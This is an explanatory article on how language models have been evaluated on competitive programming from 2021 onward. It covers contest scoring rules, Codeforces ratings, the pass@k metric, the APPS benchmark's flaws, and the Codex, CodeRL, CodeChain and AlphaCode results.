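# Language models in competitive programming: progress from 2021 to 2026, comparison with human contestants, and the record of forecasts

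## How programming contests work and how a language model is scored on them

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs to solve precisely stated algorithmic problems within a time limit. An automatic judge runs each submission on test inputs, with limits on running time and memory. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the yearly world contest for school students, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the one for university teams. Websites such as Codeforces run open rounds all year.

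Since 2021, AI researchers have used the same problems to test language models, systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write code on request. The judge determines whether an answer is right, and thousands of people have usually tried the same problem, so researchers can rank a model directly against humans. Models solved almost none of the harder problems in 2021, but in July 2026 an AI system outscored every human finalist at one of the hardest contests. The significance of these results depends on how contests score people and what changes when the contestant is a machine.

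### One problem, two programs

CSES, a Finnish collection of practice problems, includes, for example, *Maximum Subarray Sum*. The input is a list of whole numbers, and the program must print the largest sum of any unbroken, nonempty stretch of the list. The list can hold up to 200,000 numbers, each between minus one billion and one billion, and the program must finish within one second. In the sample included in the problem statement, the list is −1, 3, −2, 5, 3, −5, 2, 2 and the answer is 9, from the stretch 3, −2, 5, 3.

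The natural approach is to fix a starting point, extend the stretch to the right one number at a time, and remember the best total so far:

```
best = x[0]
for a from 0 to n-1:
    total = 0
    for b from a to n-1:
        total = total + x[b]
        best = max(best, total)
```

This program is correct but far too slow. The innermost lines run once for every pair of start and end, or about 20 billion times on the full-size input. The USACO Guide, a training site for the American olympiad, conservatively estimates a judging machine's speed at 100 million operations a second, or perhaps 500 million in good conditions. Even at the higher speed, the program would take about 40 seconds. In the *Time complexity* chapter of his *Competitive Programmer's Handbook*, Antti Laaksonen timed this method at 5.3 seconds on 100,000 numbers. The full-size input is twice as long and has four times as many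 pairs, so it would take about 21 seconds on his faster machine.

The fast program rests on one observation. The best stretch that ends exactly at position k is either the number at k alone, or that number joined to the best stretch ending one place earlier. So a single pass is enough:

```
best = x[0]
here = x[0]
for k from 1 to n-1:
    here = max(x[k], here + x[k])
    best = max(best, here)
```

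On the sample, `here` takes the values −1, 3, 1, 6, 9, 4, 6, 8, and the largest is 9. Laaksonen's timing for this method rounds to 0.0 seconds even on ten million numbers. Experienced contestants guess from the limits that a method about this fast must exist. Laaksonen's rule of thumb is that, with a one-second limit, a method whose work grows with the square of n is fast enough for a list of up to 5,000 numbers, but a list of up to a million needs a method whose work grows roughly in proportion to n.

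Both programs print 9 on the sample, so the sample does not distinguish them. A solution must normally also pass every hidden test, which is an input the contestant cannot see. Some hidden tests contain very long lists, on which the slow program gets the verdict "time limit exceeded". Others catch mistakes, such as submitting Laaksonen's code unchanged. That code solves a variant that allows an empty stretch with sum 0, so on a list of negative numbers it would print 0, but the correct answer on CSES is the largest number in the list. Sums in this problem can also reach 200 trillion, so it is a mistake to store them in an ordinary 32-bit integer, which overflows a little above 2 billion.

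Models are harder to test because contest sites publish their problems but keep the tests secret, and homemade tests tend to be weak. *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from DeepMind's AlphaCode website showing that a program that passes every test in CodeContests, a widely used problem set, may still be wrong (about 4 percent) or too slow (about 42 percent). The paper also reports that 30 of 100 randomly chosen problems accept more than one correct output. Judging these requires a special checking program, which the sites rarely publish. *CODEELO* avoids both problems by using a bot to submit the model's code to Codeforces and read the verdict.

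### The formats

Contestants in a Codeforces round get two hours to solve five problems under the default rules that Mike Mirzayanov, the site's founder, posted around 2012, though recent rounds often have more problems. Each problem loses 1/250 of its starting value per minute, and each earlier submission on it deducts 50 points, but the score for a solved problem cannot fall below 30 percent of the starting value. A contestant who solves a 500-point problem in minute 40 on the second try gets 500 − 80 − 50 = 370 points. During the round, the judge runs only a small set of "pretests". It runs the full tests afterward, and solutions that passed the pretests regularly fail them. Contestants who give up the right to resubmit a problem can also "hack" other contestants' solutions to it by reading the code and proposing an input that breaks it. A successful hack earns 100 points. Rounds come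 in divisions, from Div. 1 for strong contestants to Div. 4 for beginners.

LeetCode, a site that many people use to prepare for job interviews, labels each problem easy, medium or hard. One set of study notes, for example, is titled *53. Maximum Subarray (Medium)*, after the problem's number, name and label. These labels are coarse and do not correspond to a level of human skill the way Codeforces problem ratings do. A "hard" problem can be routine for a strong contestant.

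At the IOI, contestants work alone on two days, with five hours each day for three tasks. Each task is worth 100 points, for a total of 600 over both days. The contest rules (IOI, 2025) divide every task into subtasks with their own points. A subtask's score is that of its worst test case, so one failure usually loses the subtask, but contestants keep their best result on each subtask across all submissions. Someone whose first program earns 30 points on one subtask and 10 on another, and whose second earns 0 and 40, ends with 70. Subtasks also let a weak solution earn some of the points. In *P1115 Maximum Subarray Sum*, the version of the problem above on the Chinese practice site Luogu, 40 percent of the tests have lists of at most 2,000 numbers, which the slow program handles easily. If the IOI had made those tests a subtask, the slow program would earn only that subtask's points.

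The ICPC gives no partial credit. At its World Finals, teams of three share one computer for five hours. According to a reply in the Codeforces thread *For many of the contests, it says that they will use "ICPC rules"*, these contests usually have about 10 to 16 problems, rank teams by the number solved, and break ties by total time, which includes 20 extra minutes for each wrong attempt on a problem the team later solves. A team that solves one problem at minute 30 after two wrong attempts, and another at minute 100 on its first attempt, has a total time of 170 minutes. University contests that feed the ICPC rank teams by the same two numbers, as in the *Technical rules* of the Czech contest CTU Open.

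AtCoder, a Japanese site, invites its top performers to the AtCoder World Tour Finals, which have two divisions. The Algorithm division sets problems with exact solutions, like those described so far. The Heuristic division sets an optimisation task, such as packing, routing or scheduling, for which nobody expects a perfect answer in the time available, and the best score wins. This difference matters a great deal for an AI system. A heuristic program can always be improved a little and the judge never declares the task solved, so the system benefits from long stretches of trial and adjustment.

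### The Codeforces rating

Most claims that a model has reached some human level lean on one number, the Codeforces rating. It descends from the Elo system in chess. If contestant A has rating $R_A$ and contestant B has rating $R_B$, the probability that A finishes ahead of B is

$$P(A \text{ ahead of } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two contestants with equal ratings each have a 0.5 probability of beating the other. A lead of 200 points raises the higher-rated contestant's probability to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. According to Mirzayanov's original 2010 post on the system, the site calculates each contestant's expected place before each update. A commenter there explains that this is 1 plus the sum, over all other contestants, of the probability of losing to them. A contestant rated 3000 should come first in a field rated 1000, but about halfway down in a field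 rated 2999. A contestant's rating rises if they place better than expected and falls if they place worse, and it changes more when the gap between actual and expected place is wider.

Problems are rated on the same scale as contestants, with difficulties from 800 to 3500. A contestant has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem on first sight when its difficulty equals their rating. In *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*, Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues (2026) replace the opponent's rating in the formula above with the problem's difficulty, which gives a contestant rated 1600 about a 9 percent chance of solving a problem rated 2000.

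The site gives each range of ratings a title. The percentages in the table come from two counts. Quan and colleagues used the public ratings of all users in November 2024. A Codeforces user, 123gjweq2, counted 89,352 active users in March 2024, treating as active anyone who had entered at least six contests, including at least one in the previous six months.

| Title | Rating | Share of all users below the band (Quan and colleagues) | Share of active users below the band (123gjweq2) |
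|---|---|---|---|
| Newbie | up to 1199 | – | – |
| Pupil | 1200–1399 | 59% | 55% |
| Specialist | 1400–1599 | 77% | – |
| Expert | 1600–1899 | 90% | – |
| Candidate master | 1900–2099 | 97% | 94% |
| Master | 2100–2299 | 98–99% | – |
| International master | 2300–2399 | over 99% | – |
| Grandmaster | 2400–2599 | over 99% | 99.2% |
| International grandmaster | 2600–2999 | over 99% | – |
| Legendary grandmaster | 3000 and above | over 99% | 99.93% |

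The median rating was 1073 among all users and 1143 among active ones. A claim that a model "beats 97 percent of humans" therefore depends on which humans are counted. Counting all users makes the model look better, because many of them tried a contest or two and left. Even the active users are people who chose to compete, which most programmers never do. The highest rating in the November 2024 data was 4009, held by tourist, the account of Gennady Korotkevich of Belarus. In a 2026 list on Codeforces, Benq led at 3792 and tourist was eighth at 3428, so the rating a model needs to be "better than the best human" can shift by a couple of hundred points depending on the date.

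### Rating a model that never held an account

A model usually has no account or contest history, so the evaluator runs it on the problems from a past contest, computes the points it would have earned, and places it in the final standings. The evaluator then uses the Elo formula to find the model's performance rating for that contest, which is the rating at which the expected number of humans ranked above the model equals the actual number.

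$$\text{humans ahead} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r - r_i)/400}}$$

Suppose three humans with ratings 1500, 1900 and 2300 took part, and one of them finished ahead of the model. If r = 1900, their chances of finishing ahead of the model are 0.09, 0.50 and 0.91, which add up to 1.5 humans. That is too many, so r must be higher. At r = 2300 the sum is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.60, which is too few. At r = 2110 it is 0.03 + 0.23 + 0.75 = 1.01, so the model's performance rating is about 2110. Because the sum always falls as r rises, a computer can find r to any precision by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

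The performance rating depends on how the model's place is counted. Quan and colleagues put the model's rank on the left side of the equation, with first place as 1, while the version above uses the number of humans ahead. Using rank would lower the rating in the toy contest from 2110 to about 1690. In a field of thousands, a shift of one place hardly changes a mid-table result, but it can matter a great deal at the top. If nobody finishes ahead of the model, the left side of the equation above is zero, while the sum on the right approaches zero as the rating rises but never reaches it. A model that wins outright therefore has no finite performance rating unless a convention is chosen to give it one, which was only a theoretical problem in 2021 but is now a practical one.

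A rating from a single contest is also noisy. For most of the models that Quan and colleagues tested, the rating varied between contests with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, because solving one more problem can move a weak entrant past hundreds of people. Averaging over 54 contests reduced the uncertainty to about 50 points.

Baggio and colleagues use another method, which needs no standings. They take a set of problems with known difficulties, record which ones the model solved, and find the rating that makes this record most probable. Without the correction described below, this is the rating at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number. For example, a model that solves two of three problems with difficulties 1600, 2000 and 2400 gets a rating of about 2210, whichever two it solves. The correction is a "prior", an assumption about where ratings typically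 lie, which pulls the estimate toward a chosen average. It keeps a model that solved everything from again having an infinite rating, but that model's rating then depends heavily on the assumption. The method also doesn't penalize slow solutions or failed attempts, both of which lower a human contestant's rank.

### pass@k and strict accuracy

Many benchmarks skip the human scale and report how many problems the model solves. Here the complication is that a language model produces a different program each time it runs. The standard measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs is correct. To estimate it for one problem, an evaluator draws n programs, where n is at least k, counts the number c that pass all the tests, and computes

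$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain only failures. With ten programs, two of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs and 56 ways to choose five from the eight failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, here 0.2. The simpler estimate 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, here 1 − 0.8⁵ or 0.67, is too low on average. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all problems.

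The same model thus scores 20 percent on this problem by pass@1, the first-try rate, and 78 percent by pass@5. Both figures are valid, but pass@5, unlike pass@1, assumes that something outside the model will pick out the correct program from the five. In a contest, only the judge can do this, and each wrong submission carries a penalty.

Another scoring choice is how to count programs that pass some tests and fail others. Strict accuracy is the share of problems for which a program passes every test. Lenient accuracy is the average share of tests passed. The slow program from the start of this section would earn at least 40 percent on Luogu's tests under the lenient measure and nothing under the strict one. If three programs pass 10, 9 and 5 of their ten tests, the lenient average is 80 percent and strict accuracy is 33 percent. Codeforces and the ICPC count only complete solutions, so strict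 accuracy is the measure to compare with human contest results. The lenient average mostly reflects programs that handle small or trivial inputs, and a forecaster who confuses the two measures can badly misjudge how close a model is to solving the problems.

### When a comparison with humans is fair

Human contestants all work under the same rules, but anyone evaluating a model has to choose which of those rules to apply. Six of these choices matter most.

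Most formats reward speed, so a model's score depends on how the evaluator counts its time. Quan and colleagues assumed that a model answers within the first minute of the round, and so applied no time penalty. Under the Codeforces default rules, a 500-point problem is then worth nearly all of its 500 points to the model, and 380 to a human who needs an hour. The model therefore finishes ahead of a human who solves the same problems. It is arguable whether this is unfair, because the model usually is faster and speed is part of what the rating measures. But readers tend to take the rating as a measure only of the ability to solve hard problems, when it also reflects speed. An evaluator can also let a model work for longer than the contest lasted, which gives it time that no human contestant had.

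The number of submissions is easier to match. The IOI allows contestants 50 submissions per task, while Codeforces and the ICPC penalize failed submissions. Quan and colleagues allowed a model eight attempts and applied the usual penalty for failed ones, which is close to human conditions and may slightly understate the model's ability. Generating a thousand programs and counting the problem as solved if any of them passes does not measure how a model would perform under contest rules.

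Every human contestant can run a program before submitting it, and good contestants do this heavily. They write a slow, obviously correct program as well as the fast one, run both on thousands of small random inputs, and look for cases where the outputs differ. A language model can do the same if it has a terminal, but one that can only write out an answer is at a disadvantage when compared with humans. Baggio and colleagues cite ratings of 2706 and 2719 for o3 and o4-mini-high, two OpenAI models from 2025, which had both a terminal and internet access.

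Human contests differ in their rules on internet access. Codeforces contestants may read anything online as long as they do not copy someone else's code. The IOI bans both internet access and books, and a contestant can be disqualified for sending a single "ping" to another machine. A model with a search tool might therefore compete under roughly the same conditions as humans in an ordinary Codeforces round, but not in an IOI. On a past contest, search gives the model more than a small advantage because the official solutions are online.

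The largest gap is probably in computing power, which contest rules barely restrict because no human could make use of more. A contestant has one workstation. A laboratory can run many copies of a model in parallel, have them test each other's programs, and submit the one that survives. *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 40.0 percent of CodeContests with one pass per problem, and 82.4 percent inside a framework where four cooperating agents plan, write, test and attack a solution before submitting it. These figures come from the framework's developers, and the framework also draws on a store of earlier problems and solutions. Both scores are labelled pass@1, so a reader can't tell from the label whether a score is for a first draft or for a program that went through a long round of checking.

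Finally, a model can be tested on a live contest or a past one. The problems and solutions of a past contest may be in the model's training data (contamination, which later proved a serious flaw in some early results). The evaluator also knows the outcome before deciding whether to publish it, and can try several set-ups and report the best. A live entry rules out most of this, because the problems are new, the contest's time limit applies, and the set-up is fixed before anyone has seen the problems. Live entries are rarer, partly because the contest sites do not want them. Codeforces restricts the use of AI in its rounds, so Quan and colleagues used their method only on contests that had already ended.

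## 2021: The APPS benchmark, Codex and the first scores

Until 2021, researchers mostly graded model-written code by how closely its text matched a reference solution, which is a poor guide to whether a program works. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, graded it by running it on tests, as a contest judge does. Their benchmark, the Automated Programming Progress Standard (APPS), came out in May 2021 and supplied most of the early scores for language models on contest problems.

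### What APPS contains

APPS has 10,000 problems from seven public sites: AtCoder, CodeChef, Codeforces, Codewars, HackerRank, Kattis and LeetCode. They come with 131,777 test cases and 232,421 human-written solutions, and are split evenly between training and testing. The model receives a problem statement, which averages 293 words, and writes a solution in Python.

Each site has its own difficulty scale, so Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the problems into three levels. Introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string, suit a programmer with one or two years of experience. Interview problems resemble the questions in technical job interviews and may involve trees or graphs. Competition problems are at the level of the most advanced school and university contests, including the IOI. The test half has 1,000 introductory, 3,000 interview and 1,000 competition problems.

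The first models tested on APPS were two sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019; GPT-Neo, an open model whose training data already included some code; and the much larger GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-2 models and GPT-Neo, training them further on the problems and solutions in the training half of the benchmark. They gave GPT-3 only two worked examples in its prompt. Each cell below gives the average share of tests passed, then strict accuracy, both in percent.

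| Model (parameters) | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | 5.64 / 1.00 | 6.93 / 0.33 | 4.37 / 0.00 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 7.40 / 1.30 | 9.11 / 0.70 | 5.05 / 0.00 |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 14.68 / 3.90 | 9.85 / 0.57 | 6.54 / 0.00 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 0.57 / 0.20 | 0.65 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.00 |

GPT-3 solved three problems out of 5,000. The one interview-level problem it solved is a game in which two players take turns subtracting from a number n. The first player must subtract an even amount and the second an odd amount, and whoever cannot move loses. The first player wins exactly when n is even, so a program only has to check that, and GPT-3 may have guessed or memorized the solution. About 59 percent of GPT-3's programs for introductory problems had syntax errors, compared with about 3 percent of GPT-Neo's.

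The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, reporting that GPT-Neo passes about 20 percent of the tests on introductory problems. That figure uses the best of five programs for each problem and gives credit for partial success. By strict accuracy, GPT-Neo solved 5.5 percent of these problems in five tries and 3.9 percent in one.

The average also gives credit to trivial programs. If a problem's answer is always YES or NO, a program that only prints NO passes every test where NO is correct. At competition level, GPT-Neo passed 6.5 percent of the tests but solved no problems. The average can even rank difficulty levels in the wrong order. Both GPT-2 models passed a larger share of tests at interview level than at introductory level, but solved a smaller share of the problems. Hendrycks and colleagues reported the average because strict accuracy was so close to zero that it could hide real improvement.

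### Codex and the value of many tries

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, July 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex, a GPT model with up to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 159 GB of Python from public GitHub repositories. A version of it powered GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. The dataset was so large that starting from a GPT model already trained on ordinary text sped up training but did not improve the final model.

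On HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems handwritten by the Codex team, Codex solved 28.8 percent on the first try, while GPT-3 solved none. APPS was far harder. Codex had no fine-tuning on APPS, so Chen and colleagues included one example from the problem statement in each prompt to show the expected format. They generated 1,000 programs per problem. The "raw" scores are ordinary pass@k. For the "filtered" scores, they first kept only the programs that passed the three example tests in the problem statement.

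| Codex, percent solved | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass@1 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Raw pass@5 | 9.65 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Raw pass@100 | 20.20 | 2.04 | 1.05 |
| Raw pass@1000 | 25.02 | 3.70 | 3.23 |
| Filtered pass@1 | 22.78 | 2.64 | 3.04 |
| Filtered pass@5 | 24.52 | 3.23 | 3.08 |

On the first try, Codex was no better than the fine-tuned GPT-Neo, though using the same sampling setting for every value of k probably lowered its pass@1 slightly. With a thousand tries per problem, Codex solved six times as many introductory problems as it did with one, and over a hundred times as many competition problems. So it could sometimes write correct programs for problems it almost never solved in a single try.

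Even with 1,000 tries per problem, Codex left three quarters of the introductory problems unsolved, and going from 100 to 1,000 tries added only five percentage points to the share it solved. It had a fair chance on a minority of problems and almost none on the rest. If it had had the same 4.14 percent chance on every problem, a thousand tries would have solved practically all of them.

The filtered scores are more relevant to contests, where nobody may submit a thousand programs. Submitting one candidate that passed the three examples solved 22.78 percent of introductory problems, nearly as many as had a correct program anywhere among the thousand candidates. Human contestants see the same examples, so the filter uses no information that they lack. However, the method requires generating a thousand programs per problem, more than any human could write during a contest.

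Many of the remaining failures were correct but slow programs, like the one in the previous section. Chen and colleagues gave each program three seconds to run. If they had counted programs that failed only because they exceeded this limit as passing, raw pass@1000 at interview level would have risen from 3.70 to 7.94 percent.

### From CodeRL to GPT-4o

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate human solutions piece by piece, without checking whether its programs run. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also used test results in training. The model writes programs and receives a reward for each: −1 if the program does not compile, −0.6 if it crashes, −0.3 if it fails a test, and +1 if it passes every test. The method then subtracts the reward for the model's default answer, so a program that runs but fails a test scores +0.3 if the default answer crashes. A second network, the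 "critic", learns to predict these outcomes and estimates how much each part of a program contributed to them. On new problems, the critic also picks promising fragments to restart from and failed programs to repair.

On the first try, CodeRL, a model with 770 million parameters, solved 7.08 percent of introductory APPS problems, 1.86 percent of interview problems and 0.75 percent of competition problems. It beat Codex, but unlike Codex it had been trained on the training half of APPS. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, reached 5.60, 1.00 and 0.50 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems. Sampling more programs raised CodeRL's score on competition problems to 8.91 percent, with five submissions chosen from 1,000 programs. A small version of DeepMind's AlphaCode solved 7.75 percent with five chosen from 50,000.

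Scores next rose mostly because base models improved. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a later Codex model, solved 29.3 percent of introductory problems, and GPT-3.5 solved 48.0 percent. *CodeChain* (Le, Chen and colleagues, 2023) put GPT-3.5 in a revision loop. The model writes 20 programs per problem, each split into small functions. The method then groups similar functions and gives the model the most typical one from each group as building blocks for the next 20 programs. The loop can run for five rounds.

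The loop raised GPT-3.5's score from 48.0 to 54.5 percent at introductory level and from 5.4 to 12.4 percent at competition level. All four scores are reported as pass@1, although the higher score at each level came after several batches of earlier attempts. As with Codex, much of the benefit came from running code on the example tests. In a trial on held-out introductory problems, one round of revision based on typical whole programs scored 45.5 percent when the method first discarded programs that failed the example tests, and 31.3 percent when it did not.

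*CodeT* (2022) extended the filtering idea by having the model write the tests too. This raised code-davinci-002's score by 7.4 points on introductory problems and by an insignificant amount on competition problems. With this filter added, CodeChain reached 62.7 percent on introductory problems and 15.1 percent on competition problems.

| System | Year of paper | Test problems | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
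|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2021 | 5,000 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Codex | 2021 | 5,000 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| CodeRL | 2022 | 5,000 | 7.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 5,000 | 48.0 | 19.4 | 5.4 |
| CodeChain with GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 5,000 | 54.5 | 28.1 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 2026 | probably about 140 | 63.8 | 43.5 | 17.4 |
| SEMAG with GPT-4o | 2026 | probably about 140 | 89.4 | 80.4 | 32.6 |
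| LCP with GPT-4o | 2026 | probably about 140 | 92.1 | 77.5 | 38.0 |

The forecasting site Metaculus had a question on the best first-try score at the introductory level. For two of the years in the question, Metaculus recorded CodeRL's score of 7.08 and CodeChain's score of 54.5 as the results.

The last three rows come from two papers from March 2026 and are the latest scores by level that can be traced to a paper. *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) presents LCP, and *SEMAG* (2026) presents the system of that name. Both systems use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a team of cooperating agents, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 could do on APPS.

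They also can't be compared directly with the older rows, because the test set almost certainly had only about 140 problems. SEMAG's scores, and those of the two rival methods that appear in both papers, all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 46 or 47 per level. A percentage with one decimal would match such a fraction by chance only about one time in twenty. The two papers' figures for plain GPT-4o at competition level, 17.4 and 13 percent, differ by just two problems.

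CodeChain with GPT-4 scored 71.1 percent on introductory problems, 55.0 percent on interview problems and 23.3 percent on competition problems. These scores can look like a big jump in 2023, but they come from an even smaller sample of 20 problems, only three of them at competition level. *CodeChain* states the sample size. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey, lists the scores in the same table as results from the full test set.

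### Why laboratories moved on

The problems and their solutions were public from the start. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand partly because more than ten public GitHub repositories held solutions to Codeforces problems, some of which are in APPS. Models did worse on harder problems, and Hendrycks and colleagues argued from this that memorization could not explain all of the early scores. But memorization could produce the same pattern, because easy problems have short solutions that are easier to memorize. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) split the test half of APPS by whether a problem had leaked into the training data of StarCoder, a family of open code models. The 7-billion-parameter version's pass@1 was 4.9 times as high on the leaked problems as on the rest. The leaked problems may also be easier on average, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

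Many problems also had few tests. The average was 21.2 per problem, but 890 problems in the test half had only two and 765 had three, together a third of that half. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand the 12 two-test problems that GPT-Neo had passed and found that 8 of the programs were wrong. They calculated a false positive rate below 1 percent by dividing the 8 by all the two-test problems that GPT-Neo had not truly solved, nearly 900 of them. But the accuracy of the score depends on the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which was two thirds in this group.

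Drawing more samples makes this worse, since each extra program is another chance for a wrong answer to pass a problem with only two tests. That may explain an odd pattern in the CodeRL results. With one try per problem, CodeRL, GPT-J and GPT-Neo all did worse on competition problems than on interview problems. With a thousand tries, all three did better on competition problems, where CodeRL scored 17.9 percent, compared with 15.7 percent on interview problems. Hendrycks and colleagues had put problems with only two tests into the test half because competition problems were scarce, so the hardest level probably had some of the weakest tests.

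Some tests did not catch slow programs either. In one of the paper's showcase examples, GPT-2's program counts how many substrings of a string of digits are even numbers by trying every start and end, and it passed all 18 tests. A fast program only has to add up the positions of the even digits, because a substring is even exactly when its last digit is.

Later users found more faults. According to *Dr. Boot* (2025), some example tests in APPS fail whatever program they are run on, and others are identical to the hidden tests, so filtering programs on the examples reveals which ones will pass. *RLTF* (2023) reports that the grading code could get stuck, so the way it ran programs had to be rewritten. Many researchers also chose their own subsets. *Magicoder* (2023) and *Effective Large Language Model Debugging with Best-first Tree Search* (2024) both report results under the name APPS, but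 the first used 300 problems from the test half and the second used 300 from the training half, each with at least ten tests.

Newer benchmarks fixed some of these problems. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) introduced CodeContests, which included extra generated tests that cut the rate of false positives from 62 to 4 percent by the paper's own estimate. LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems from recent contests, so an evaluator can test a model on problems that appeared after its training. Laboratories also wanted to compare their models with people, but APPS has no human scores or ratings.

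Academic groups still use APPS. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) and *Bridging the Gap between User Intent and LLM* (2026) both test on 300 APPS problems alongside LiveCodeBench. *MAS-OPD* (September 2026) includes APPS among its six benchmarks.

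## 2022–2023: AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2

Codex had shown that a model can solve many problems in a thousand tries that it almost never solves in one. In February 2022 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, announced AlphaCode, which raised the number of tries to as many as a million and added a method for choosing a few programs to submit. AlphaCode was the first AI system to place near the middle of the field in Codeforces contests, although DeepMind simulated its participation after the contests had ended. AlphaCode 2 followed in December 2023 with much the same design and a far stronger language model.

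### From a million programs to ten submissions

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* describes two stages of training. DeepMind first trained a language model on 715 GB of public GitHub code in 12 programming languages. The largest version had 41 billion parameters. A model trained only on GitHub code writes fluent code but solves very few contest problems, so DeepMind fine-tuned it on CodeContests, a dataset it built from Codeforces and older collections. CodeContests has 13,328 training problems, most with hundreds of accepted and rejected human submissions. It also has 117 validation problems, which the team used to compare designs, and 165 test problems.

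During fine-tuning, each problem had a header listing its difficulty rating, topic tags such as "greedy", the programming language, and whether the submission was correct. At contest time the header always contained "correct solution", so the model could learn from rejected programs in training without imitating their mistakes.

DeepMind also changed what the training rewarded. Ordinary training pushes a model to give some probability to every human solution of a problem, but a contestant needs only one. A method called GOLD therefore gives each small piece of code a weight that depends on the probability P the model already assigns to it. In AlphaCode the weight was

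$$w = \max(\sqrt{P},\ 0.05)$$

GOLD gives a piece with probability 0.81 a weight of 0.9 and a piece with probability 0.01 a weight of 0.1, so the model learns mostly from the kinds of solutions it can already write. Together, GOLD, four other training changes and the clustering step described below raised the share of validation problems solved by a one-billion-parameter version from 15.2 to 24.1 percent, with 100,000 programs per problem.

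The paper's main example is *Backspace*, a Codeforces problem rated 1500. The input is two strings, s and t. The program must decide whether someone typing s from left to right can end up with t by pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. For example, "ababa" can become "ba" but not "bb". The strings can have 100,000 letters, so a program cannot try every combination of keypresses.

AlphaCode's program solves the problem by comparing the strings from the end. If the last letters match, it moves one place to the left in both. If they differ, the typist must have pressed Backspace instead of typing the last letter of s. Backspace also deletes the letter before it, so the program skips two letters of s. With "ababa" and "bb", the final a does not match b, so the program skips it and the b before it. It then skips another a and b, which leaves only one a, so the answer is no.

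To find such a program, AlphaCode first writes up to a million candidates, half in Python and half in C++. Codeforces publishes ratings and tags only after a contest, so DeepMind put random ones in the header, which also made the candidates more varied. The tags influence what the model writes. On *Gregor and Cryptography*, a problem about remainders, the model wrote 29 correct programs in 2,048 tries with the tag "number theory" and 9 with "brute force".

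As with Codex, the system then keeps only the candidates that pass the examples in the problem statement. On problems that the largest model solved, about 1.5 percent of candidates passed. Many candidates that pass are still wrong. The example for *Backspace* has four yes-or-no cases, so a program that guesses at random passes one time in sixteen.

The system then clusters the remaining programs by their behavior. A separate model, trained to write test inputs from problem statements, produces 50 new inputs. The correct outputs are unknown, and some inputs break the problem's rules, but they are used only to check which programs agree. The system runs up to 8,192 of the remaining programs on these inputs and groups those with identical outputs. It then submits one program from the largest cluster, one from the next largest, and so on, up to ten. DeepMind attributes the success of this order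 to correct programs all behaving alike, while incorrect ones fail in many different ways.

| Stage | Programs left (average for problems the largest model solved) |
|---|---|
| Sampling | 1,000,000 |
| Filtering on the examples | about 14,700 |
| Entering clustering | up to 8,192 |
| Submission | at most 10 |

Suppose that 2,000 of the 14,700 survivors are correct. Ten random picks would include at least one correct program with probability

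$$1 - \binom{12700}{10} \Big/ \binom{14700}{10} \approx 0.77$$

If the correct programs form the largest cluster, the first submission solves the problem. Clustering raised the largest model's score on the validation problems only modestly, from 31.8 to 34.2 percent, because on many problems few or no candidates were correct. Filtering helped far more. When DeepMind picked ten programs at random without filtering, generating more candidates hardly improved the score.

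### Ten contests in December 2021

DeepMind tested AlphaCode on all ten Codeforces contests held between 1 and 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. With the site's permission, the team simulated entering each contest with 7,500 of Google's AI chips generating programs throughout, and submitted the chosen programs to the real judge. It repeated the evaluation twice using the same programs in a different order, so the differences between runs understate how much luck affected the results.

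On average, 54.3 percent of contestants finished ahead of AlphaCode. DeepMind called this "top 54.3%", a flattering description of a rank slightly below the median. In the first run, AlphaCode solved 15 problems over the ten contests and needed 36 submissions to do so, or 2.4 per solved problem. Solving one or two problems per contest quickly was enough to finish not far below the middle of the field.

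The hardest problem that AlphaCode solved within ten submissions was rated 1700. It also solved one rated 1800, but in only one of the three runs and after 91 wrong submissions. When DeepMind removed the limit of ten, the share of contestants ranked ahead of AlphaCode fell to 48.8 percent, and its average number of submissions per solved problem rose to 28.8. On one problem rated 900, near the bottom of the scale, AlphaCode submitted 359 wrong programs before a correct one.

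Because AlphaCode solved so few problems, small differences in time and wrong submissions could change its rank a lot. In one contest, it solved only the easiest problem within ten submissions in all three runs. In two of the runs, its first submission was correct, and slightly under half of the contestants finished ahead of it. In the third, it made four wrong submissions first and took a few minutes longer, and 91 percent finished ahead of it.

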